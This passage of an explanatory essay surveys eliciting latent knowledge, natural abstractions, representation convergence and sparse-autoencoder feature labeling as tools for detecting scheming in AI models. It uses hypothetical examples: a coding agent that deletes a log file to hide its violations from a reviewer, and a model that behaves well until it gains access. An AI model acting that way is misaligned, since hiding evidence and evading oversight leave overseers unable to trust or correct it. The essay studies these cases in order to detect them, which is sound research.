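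AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. The breaker replies that a network may learn some things through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, far more efficiently than people can learn them in a form they understand. For example, training a program to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. The builder can then propose searching directly for the model of the world that would let people predict best, and having people adopt it as their own. But the best model might contain no variable for "diamond" or "thief", and then the people using it could label only the video. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample ontology mismatch.

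Other proposals keep the labels unchanged and penalize the human simulator for the way it works. A penalty on complexity helps only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. It may be, because the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while a translator only needs to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters, whatever the predictor. If the predictor tracks whole objects, a translator might need 1 million, and the penalty would favor it. If the predictor tracks physical fields, the translator has to reconstruct atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can identify a diamond. If that takes 50 million parameters, the penalty would favor the simulator.

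A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, over the simulator, which has to work through the human model for every question. The breaker replies that human reasoning about the training cases may be easy. The simulator would then need only a fixed amount of computation, while a translator for a predictor with 10 trillion variables might have to read a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for this penalty than for the one on complexity, because some inferences are extremely hard and a clever training set might force the simulator to perform them. But a very hard case, such as an encrypted message, could defeat both reporters, giving neither an advantage.

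The builder can also penalize a reporter for depending on what a human would see. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the video, so a reporter that needs the video to answer may be a human simulator. If a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a painted screen that tears an hour later, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen tears.

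A more careful thief defeats this penalty. The thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people watching will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief later takes it. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training cases, training may select it.

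Checks across recordings run into similar trouble. If two recordings are nearly identical except that tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is exposed as a bad reporter. But a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, and because the checks are human, passing them might take no more computation when the predictor is larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

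The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90 percent of the submissions into families by their counterexamples, and most explore approaches that ARC had already considered. One proposal, from Sam Marks, requires the reporter to be continuous. Continuity is appealing because the detour c* makes a sudden jump. It maps a history in which the fake picture hangs slightly crooked to "fake", but maps the same history with the picture straightened to "real". A good translation would send neighboring histories to neighboring places. However, it is difficult to decide which of the AI's histories are neighbors without already having a translation.

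All these counterexamples describe predictors that could exist, but none includes an estimate of how likely such predictors are. A predictor that represents the world as physical fields is also quite unlike a language model, which learned mostly from human writing. So the game shows that the fixes aren't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that they would usually fail.

### Readings that make every answer true

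A further objection, from logic, applies even to a reporter that maps words onto parts of the network. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each word. "The diamond is present" can be true because the reporter connects "diamond" with the predictor's variable for diamonds, or because it connects "diamond" with a variable for eggs that happens to have the right values. Training requires only that the human labels be true under the reporter's interpretation, and many interpretations may meet that requirement.

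Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables and people have labeled 10 recordings as "diamond present" or "diamond absent". A variable with random values will match all 10 labels with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 977 of the million would match by luck. With 1,000 labels, the chance for any one variable falls below 1 in 10³⁰¹, which rules out luck for single variables. But a reporter can also combine variables, and more labels don't rule out contrived combinations that match them. If the reporter can use any function of the million variables, it can reproduce any set of labels, provided that no two recordings with different labels have identical values for every variable.

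A reporter could first predict the human's answer and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have standard methods for building one. Such a reporter would technically be translating, but it would be wrong about hidden tampering just as often as a human simulator.

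The best reply is that a reading of a variable has to fit what the variable does. According to Christiano and colleagues, one sign of knowledge is a feature that reliably correlates with some fact in the world and helps the model predict well because of that correlation. A variable for eggs would fail this test, and inspectors could discover this by changing the variable and checking whether the predicted video changed as it would for a missing diamond. As with feature labels, though, the results of such interventions may fit more than one reading. Developers would also need a way to build the test into training, where a reporter might learn to pass it by other means.

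Another remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts and to trace each variable from the moment it forms. The name "Neptune" refers to the planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. The history of an internal variable might likewise show what it came to stand for. But the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, including any tendency to force alien concepts into familiar categories.

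### Whether scheming is a question with a clear answer

Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit their problem to questions that people already understand and that anyone who knew the facts would answer the same way. The reporter does not have to teach anyone a new concept. It fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though the model understands the question and knows better. Christiano and colleagues explicitly contrast these questions about the outside world with questions about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

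That excludes "Is this model scheming?", since nobody can answer it without deciding what the model is trying to do. But inspectors can replace much of it with permitted questions about files, disks and people. When the coding agent from the earlier example deletes a log file, they can ask whether the file recorded something the agent did against its instructions, whether the disk was about to run out of space, and whether the reviewer will now believe that nothing went wrong.

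Reviewers can also ask why things look the way they do. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one at 7:05. At 7:06, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks familiar because nothing happened to it, even if the replacement relied on principles that nobody in the room understood. Similarly, "there were no violations" is plainly the wrong explanation for clean logs if the agent removed the evidence. A reviewer can understand this without learning the alien concept the agent used to decide when to act.

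A scheme that hasn't started yet is harder to expose, because a model that behaves well until its developers give it more access has left no false evidence for a reporter to explain. Inspectors could ask whether anyone will have switched off the monitoring software six months after release, but the model may contain no prediction that specific, only the conclusion that more access would be useful. Christiano replies to a similar worry that an AI steering toward a distant outcome must be reasoning about long-term consequences in some form, and that people need honest access to that reasoning. If so, the reporter must translate abstract strategy as well as facts about objects, and people will find strategy much harder to label with confidence.

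A scheming model also differs from the vault's predictor in having plans of its own, and it might shape its activations to mislead the reporter. Christiano and colleagues treat this learned goal-seeking as the other main difficulty and expect progress on honest reporters to carry over to deceptive models. In both cases, developers have to find a penalty that favors honesty over another policy that scores equally well in training.

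A deeper problem is what honesty would mean if the ontologies don't match. Friedl and colleagues call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest if no other value of Y is more probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. This definition requires Y to be a variable in that model. They assume that the agent and developers share all their variables, and leave open what an honest answer would be if Y corresponded to nothing in the agent's model. Scheming might be such a case, because a model could hide its actions from a reviewer without having any variable for "scheming", just as a cat can stalk a bird without the concept of an ambush. The questions about the log file are less likely to have this problem, because an agent that manages files and anticipates a reviewer probably has variables for both.

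### Work on the problem in 2025 and 2026

Experiments on hidden knowledge have mostly used knowledge that people can put into words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a keyword such as "gold", an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. The researchers then tried to extract the secrets, partly by inspecting the models' internal states. Because they knew each secret in advance, they could tell when a method had worked. This also limits what the tests can show about alien concepts, since every correct answer was a familiar word or fact.

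*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. During training, the model receives feedback from evaluators of different quality and learns to take that quality into account. In use, it is meant to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This might well improve on imitating the evaluators people have. But the model has to extrapolate from imperfect evaluators to an ideal one that nobody has provided, and it could end up behaving as if its judge were a very perceptive human who still lacks the missing concept. The breaker's reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would behave this way.

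ARC has moved from training reporters to explaining networks. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* sets out a plan to find mechanistic explanations for how networks behave in training, use them to predict behavior in new situations, and train against the predictions. The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case existed. In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, though these goals go beyond reporters.

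The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds a reason to doubt that anyone could read every finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal no more than running the network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structures as they form, just as the remedy for contrived readings would follow each variable from its beginning. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that the method would have to explain scheming reliably even when scheming doesn't improve the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't improve it. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group now had clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, but not necessarily more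 comforting ones.

ARC would use its explanations, which people might never read, to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. If this worked, it would therefore count mainly against premise 4, that no method works without interpretation. The same is true of mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, though ARC has mostly put that work on hold.

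Premise 3, that inspectors would never get the missing concept, could be true even with perfect direct translators. Inspectors would learn that the agent had deleted the log to mislead a reviewer, but never acquire the concept it had used to plan the deletion. This partial translation would be enough to act on, as with Cappelen and Dever's bridging. Christiano argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand, and a scheme against overseers is bound to have such consequences.

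The work on latent knowledge supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which inspectors have a translation but no good reason to trust it. A reporter that scored 1,000 out of 1,000 could be either kind, and more questions of the same sort would not reveal which. The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders, which train one model to put another's activations into words, unless something besides the plausibility of the text ties the words to the computation. Inspectors who judged a translator by its answers alone could miss a scheme that the model represented clearly. If they could also change the variables the translator supposedly reads, and confirm that the model's behavior changed to match, they would have a kind of evidence that the impossibility theorem doesn't cover.

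## Natural abstractions and the case for shared concepts

Premise 1, that a capable model may scheme by means of alien concepts, depends on a model being able to form concepts very different from human ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it much more useful than others, so very different minds will settle on similar summaries. If so, people would already have most of a model's concepts or could easily learn them, however strange its activations look.

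### Three claims in one hypothesis

A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running. The mouse can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise drowns out any effect a hair might have on it. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, use this example to explain why animals with very different aims might track the same few variables. Wentworth, they note, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

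- Abstractability: small summaries are enough to predict most of what matters about large systems.
- Human-compatibility: people use these summaries.
- Convergence: many other kinds of mind use them too.

Hardly anyone disputes some version of abstractability, since people predict what a computer will do without tracking its electrons. But convergence can be true even if human-compatibility is false. Suppose ten companies train models to run offices, and all ten models converge on the same 500 variables to summarize what happens there. People use 300 of these and rely on cruder concepts for the rest. Abstractability and convergence would both be true, but every model would have 200 concepts that people lack, and it might use one of them to scheme. So premise 1 can still be true if human-compatibility is the only one of the three claims that fails.

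Chan and colleagues add two claims that the usual summary leaves out, one of which is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A gear has a rotational speed ω and a temperature T, and a mind could in principle track any mixture aω + bT. The hypothesis is that minds track speed and temperature rather than mixtures of the two. If models did use mixtures, inspectors would struggle to label a feature even though both quantities in it were familiar.

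The other is that any general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will get the idea from very few examples. On this view, inspectors would simply not have formed the 200 extra office concepts yet, and could learn them. Chan and colleagues allow one exception: a larger mind may keep track of more detail than people can handle.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

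To make the hypothesis precise, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define what makes a summary natural. A latent is a variable that an agent infers but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
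- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 20 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent. They flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. X₁ is the first batch of flips, X₂ is the second, and Λ is the coin's bias, either 0.2 or 0.8.

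Mediation holds exactly, because the first batch doesn't help someone who already knows the bias predict the second. Someone who doesn't know the bias would give the first flip of the second batch a 50 percent chance of landing heads, then raise this to 80 percent after seeing 790 heads in the first batch. Someone who knew that the bias was 0.8 would say 80 percent both before and after seeing the first batch.

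Redundancy holds almost exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so 790 heads and 210 tails give odds of 4⁵⁸⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁴⁹ to 1. The second batch might have 811 heads, but it would point to the same bias. Someone who guesses 0.8 if most flips in one batch are heads, and 0.2 otherwise, will be wrong less than once in 10⁹⁶ tries.

Other summaries of the same flips meet only one of the conditions. The exact number of heads in the first batch, 790, is a mediator because it captures everything that batch reveals about the bias, but it can't be worked out from the second batch. The number of flips is obvious from either batch but doesn't explain why the batches resemble each other. Each part must also contain enough flips to reveal the bias. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, the bias would still mediate between them, but one flip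 would leave 0.72 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias, so it would no longer be a natural latent.

Real cases are rarely as clean as the bag of coins. Wentworth and Lorell give a version where the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and the summary is whether most of a batch landed heads. The two batches sometimes disagree when the bias is close to one half, and on average the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Their theorems allow for errors of this kind. Another of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and chunks that are far apart have almost nothing else in common.

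### Why natural latents translate

Wentworth and Lorell then consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who use different latents to model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent is a mediator. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

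The exact case has a short proof. Since Alice's latent is redundant, she can compute it from either part:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are also always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

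For the converse, suppose Bob uses the whole first batch, X₁, as his latent. This is allowed because anyone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn from X₁ about X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to compute it from X₂ alone too.

In the coin example, Alice might think in terms of bias, while Bob tracks where the metal is thickest and how the thumb strikes the edge. If Bob's variables account for everything the two batches have in common, they also determine whether the bias is 0.2 or 0.8, even if Bob has never thought about bias.

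This is encouraging for the vault example in the work on eliciting latent knowledge. A person can check for the diamond in several independent ways, so its presence is plausibly close to a natural latent. The theorem would then guarantee that a function exists from the predictor's latents to "diamond" or "no diamond".

For premise 1, we reverse the roles, so the model is Alice and people are Bob. If the model's concept is a natural latent, and people predict the same things and can explain them, then people's own concepts already determine its value, so it could not be very alien. But suppose feature 4,117, the unexplained feature in the coding agent, combined 50 weak hints that nobody would check the files, and the result could not be reconstructed from only part of the evidence. The feature would fail the redundancy condition, and the theorem would not guarantee a translation.

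### When the model predicts better than people

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is strong, because developers build capable models partly to predict things that people can't. To see how much of the result holds without it, suppose a machine flips the coin and forces every seventh flip to land tails. A dial with seven settings determines where in each batch the forced flips begin, and nobody touches it during the break. People haven't noticed any of this and explain the flips by the bias alone, while a model has noticed and uses both the bias and the dial.

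The human concept survives in the better model. A coin with bias 0.8 now gives about 686 heads per batch and one with bias 0.2 about 171, so either batch still reveals the bias. The proof needs only one set of probabilities and works with the model's, so any latent that explains what the batches have in common must determine the bias. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that general relativity must agree with Newtonian gravity in the cases Newton's theory predicted correctly.

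The reverse translation fails because the bias does not determine the dial's setting. Under the better predictions, the bias is no longer even a mediator, because two batches with the same bias still share their forced tails. The bias and the dial together would form a natural latent for the model, but people's ontology would not include the dial.

So the theorem gives some assurance that a superior predictor will still contain human concepts, but not that people will have all of its concepts, which is the question Premise 1 concerns. People could learn about the dial in a minute if someone pointed it out. The hypothesis suggests that most of a model's extra concepts would be just as easy to learn, but this is still a conjecture. Inspectors may also be at their greatest disadvantage where it matters most, because an agent might be much better than they are at predicting how it will behave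 when unwatched.

### Gaps in the theory

Later work has answered part of the critique that Chan and colleagues published two years before this theorem. They objected that the earlier results held only in infinite limits, such as information that survives over an unlimited distance, while useful abstractions are finite. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth's group then reformulated the theory. A later post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, introduced a framework that "handles approximation well", and the 2025 theorem covers finite systems, with the errors measured in bits.

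Another objection was that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either one shows which side both are on. Physicists can also describe them by their center of mass and the distance between them. The distance shows nothing about the side, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that causes act locally, so there is a preferred way to divide the world into neighboring regions, and nobody has reason to use variables that mix distant ones. This is plausible for coins and gases, but less clear for an agent's plans. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agents agree on a division.

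The most serious objection for inspectors is that the theory leaves out how a mind encodes its information. Cryptographers have functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a network used such a function to scramble the coin's bias together with a long string of other data, the stored result would still determine the bias, but nobody could work the bias out from it. Wentworth accepted this point in 2023, and the 2025 theorem still guarantees only that a translation exists. Christiano asked whether the function c, which translates an AI's histories of the world into human ones, is simple enough for training to find, and the theorem leaves this open.

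No one has proved that training produces minds that use natural latents, either. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that a system that can pass along only limited information would tend to use them, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts. Chan and colleagues wanted experiments and described the existing evidence as mixed. In one study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of a mathematical task. One of the critics later wrote of the review, "I still stand by our critiques."

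### Whether separately trained networks agree

Researchers can at least measure convergence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find them.

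To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures with the closest activations in the vision model and the 10 captions closest to its own caption in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. Better language models tended to share more of these neighbors with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

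Such scores can rise for uninteresting reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that on some measures even unrelated activations look more alike when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputing the best match many times, and counting only similarity above this baseline.

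Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, a measure that compares the similarities among all the inputs at once, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on exact distances or the overall layout, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

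Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of 0.135 with 1,024 pictures, or about 1.4 shared neighbors out of 10, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. The overlap fell to 0.008 with 15 million pictures. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model can pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The paper concludes that the models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

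Researchers still dispute both corrections. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the inputs into one network of shortest connections and found that models increasingly share these links too, which suggested agreement on a global scale. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one. It also showed that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove a global trend. The trend kept its direction for language models compared at a fixed layer, and Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question. They attribute at least part of the drop at 15 million pictures to the requirement for ever closer neighbors.

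Scientific models are a better test for unfamiliar concepts because they learn mostly from molecules and crystals rather than from human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 of them. Models that read a molecule as a string of letters had representations partly similar to those of models that read the positions of its atoms, and models that predicted energies better had representations closer to the best model's. However, on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information. Models can therefore also have similar representations because they are missing the same information.

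### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Separately trained models could also agree on a distinction that nobody understands, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so none of this shows that people share the models' concepts. If the best of the 59 scientific models all sorted crystals by a property that predicted energy well but that no chemist had ever considered, their agreement would be excellent evidence for convergence but no evidence for human-compatibility.

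Comparisons with human minds are more relevant to that claim. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found similarities between networks and brains, and between models' and people's judgments of which images are alike. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that human minds, at least, divide up the world in much the same way before they learn the words. But these results mostly concern perception and ordinary objects, where few people expected alien concepts.

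A similarity score is also an average over the inputs that researchers chose. Suppose an agent has a variable that becomes active only when the agent holds a password and a reviewer is away. The variable would stay at zero on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, so two models could get a perfect score even if only one had it. Even if the variable were active, it might be one direction among thousands and barely affect which pictures were neighbors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic concern that an alignment score doesn't establish what a representation is about and may partly reflect spurious correlations. To find out whether people share a model's concepts, researchers have to examine its features one by one and see how many they can name.

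### Yudkowsky's expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, expects much less overlap. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace their many disagreements to a single difference. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and takes this to apply at least where it matters for safety.

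In Wentworth's rough reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view, if no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside the AI, people can't give it human goals or even instructions that mean what they intended. Interpretability researchers would find only weak correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools would not fix this. Wentworth thinks a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world, but puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the concepts at only about 10 to 20 percent.

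An extreme example is an AI that represents everything as quantum fields. It predicts perfectly what will happen in a forest but has no variable for a tree. The fields determine where the trees are, so the AI's latents contain the concept in the theorem's sense. But the function that picks out the trees might be too long for anyone to write down, and an instruction to protect the trees would depend on every detail of it. Wentworth's argument applies even if a translation is possible, because a very long one would be hard to get right.

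Like the vault predictor that tracks physical fields, this AI is a poor guide to the models people build. Computing the fields of a whole forest would take far more memory than any computer has. A network that must compress its knowledge of the forest into a few thousand numbers per token is likely to use something like the concept of a tree.

Yudkowsky's comment under Wentworth's essay is more moderate than the reconstruction. He grants that an AI may well have recognizable thoughts about electrons, but expects human and AI concepts to diverge as they move from predicting nature toward choosing actions. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For people, "easy to understand" depends partly on effort. An AI that never experienced anything like effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them.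 Yudkowsky still thinks it plausible that even "easy to understand" would have a counterpart in the AI, and suspects that his main disagreement with Wentworth is over whether developers could point an AI at any intended goal at all.

This version is harder to dismiss because the evidence on convergence has little bearing on it. The tests with pictures, captions and crystals all measure how models represent the outside world. Yudkowsky expects the divergence in reflective concepts, such as an agent's sense of which actions are open to it or which of its own plans are likely to work. Other commenters questioned whether outsiders are unable to learn such concepts. One thought people could learn to predict what an intelligent alien would find easy to understand without sharing its way of thinking, much as a zoologist can study a bat. If so, inspectors might be able to learn a model's reflective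 concepts from the outside.

### Learning from human text

Language models learn mostly from what people write, which is a further reason to expect them to share human concepts. A model can better predict how an email about a missing file will continue if it represents who took the file, who knows about it, and what the writer hopes the reader will believe. A commenter on Wentworth's essay extends this to values, arguing that treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict them. Even representing values that people profess but don't live by would help, because those values affect what people say.

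This is a strong argument that models represent many human concepts, probably stronger than anything in the theory of natural latents. It applies even to concepts that are not natural, such as the offside rule, if people write about them often enough. But a model that has every human concept can also have others, just as the model of the coin-flipping machine had both the bias and the dial. Text is full of regularities that no writer intended or noticed, and a good predictor will use those too.

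Representing a concept is also different from planning with it. The same commenter saw little reason to expect an AI's representation of human values to be related to the AI's own values. Another compared the AI to an actor who plays a murderer convincingly but has no urge to kill anyone. Similarly, a strong chess program might use a beginner's habit of bringing out the queen too early to predict the beginner's next move, but not to choose its own.

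The gap between prediction and planning is smaller in current models than in the chess program. Current models often plan in words, and the same network that predicts text also writes the plan, so it would be odd if it stopped using its human concepts whenever it chose an action. But after learning from text, many models are also trained with rewards for results, such as code that passes its tests. This training could favor variables that help get the result but that no human author ever needed, and these are the concepts about action that concern Yudkowsky.

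Ablating the coding agent's representation of the reviewer would help show which concepts its plan depends on. If the agent then leaves the log alone, it was probably planning with a concept that people share. If it deletes the log anyway, it may have made the decision with something like feature 4,117, and used its concept of a reviewer only to predict what reviewers write.

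## How many learned features people can name

Researchers can test how much a model's concepts overlap with human ones by trying to name the features that a sparse autoencoder has learned. If the model relied heavily on alien concepts, many of these features should be hard to name, but most of those tested get a description that fits fairly well. However, the tests don't cover a large part of what a network computes, and a description can pass even if it misses most of what the feature responds to.

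### How a feature gets its label

A large dictionary has far too many features for people to examine by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use language models to do the work in three steps:

1. They run the model they are studying on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. They show a language model 40 short passages in which a feature fires, with the relevant words marked, and ask for a description of what the passages have in common.
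3. They give this description and a set of new passages to a scorer, also a language model, which has to judge where the feature fires.

In a detection test, the scorer judges whether a feature fires anywhere in a passage. In a fuzzing test, some words in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on those words. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions against about 700 passages, and the fuzzing scores correlated with these ratings at 0.69. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the labeling pipeline, so comparing scores across studies is risky.

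A label can fail in two ways, which researchers measure separately:

sensitivity = passages the label correctly picks out ÷ all passages in which the feature fires

specificity = passages the label correctly rules out ÷ all passages in which the feature is silent

A label that is too narrow has low sensitivity, and one that is too broad has low specificity.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

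Suppose a feature fires in 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The 20 passages where it fires most strongly are all apologies, such as "I'm so sorry about the delay", so researchers label it "apologies". They then sort the 1,000 passages into ten groups of 100 by how strongly the feature fires, and have a scorer pick out the apologies. The scorer picks 98 from the strongest group, 90 from the second, 45 from the third and 67 from the other seven combined. It also picks 990 of the 99,000 passages where the feature doesn't fire.

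The label's specificity is 99 percent, but its sensitivity is only 30 percent (300 out of 1,000). Testing it on the strongest group alone would have given a sensitivity of 98 percent.

The weaker passages include a rejection letter to a job applicant and a notice that a museum is closed on Mondays. When the researchers change the label to "bad news for the reader", the scorer picks out 780 of the 1,000. So the concept was familiar, but the first label described it poorly. The remaining 220 passages might call for a better label, be noise, or reflect a distinction that nobody has thought of, and the score can't show which.

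Real labels have the same weakness. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found what became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when this feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than labels based on the whole range, and did especially badly on weak activations. However, some of the labels based on the whole range were too broad to be informative.

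This could mislead an inspector. If a feature of the coding agent fires strongly on file permissions and weakly whenever a reviewer is away, it will be labeled "file permissions" and look harmless. A familiar label could hide an unfamiliar concept in the same way.

### What researchers have measured

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a very small, single-layer language model. One author scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. To avoid judging only the strongest examples, the team divided each range of activation strength into 11 bands and scored bands separately, giving 412 scores across 162 features and neurons. They considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't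 even guess what the neuron stood for. The explanations fit strong activations better than weak ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its scoring on randomly chosen fragments of text to check that its high scores didn't come from testing only the strongest examples. Both papers made a good case that features are much easier to name than neurons. But a median score doesn't measure the share of features that people can name. Bricken and colleagues had also already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they fired extremely rarely or never.

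*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) comes closer to measuring the share of features people can name. Tian, Tian and Hu drew 10,000 features at random from a dictionary of about a million for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They dropped every feature for which they couldn't find 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and every feature that often failed to activate when they shortened its examples. That left 2,061 features, of which 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

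That is 65 percent of the features they tested but only 13 percent of the features they drew. Another 7 percent had labels with lower scores, and the remaining 79 percent were not tested. Many of those untested features are probably just rare rather than alien. Even a low score may mean little, because Tian and colleagues looked at some of the features with poor labels and found that the features made sense.

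They also tested the features themselves by having a language model write 10 new texts like each feature's examples and checking how often the feature fired. Of the 1,347 features with good labels, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges could not distinguish 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples. For further real examples, the figure was 83 percent. So a feature that appears to mean "watermelon" could fail to fire on many sentences about watermelons, for no reason that anyone can see.

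A feature that fires on mathematics but not on algebra resembles Goodman's "grue", but there is often a mundane explanation. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few features at once, so when a feature for algebra fires, a more general feature for mathematics may not. The gap then comes from the autoencoder and not from how the model represents mathematics.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran a harsher test of whether labels could replace a dictionary of 131,000 features, about 50 of which are active at any one token. Given the labels, a language model identified 42 percent of the active features, or about 21 of the 50. It correctly ruled out about 90 percent of the inactive ones, but at that rate it would wrongly mark about 13,000 features as active. Its guesses about how strongly a feature was active had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. EleutherAI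 concluded that with current labels it could not rewrite even one layer of a model in words without badly damaging the model's performance.

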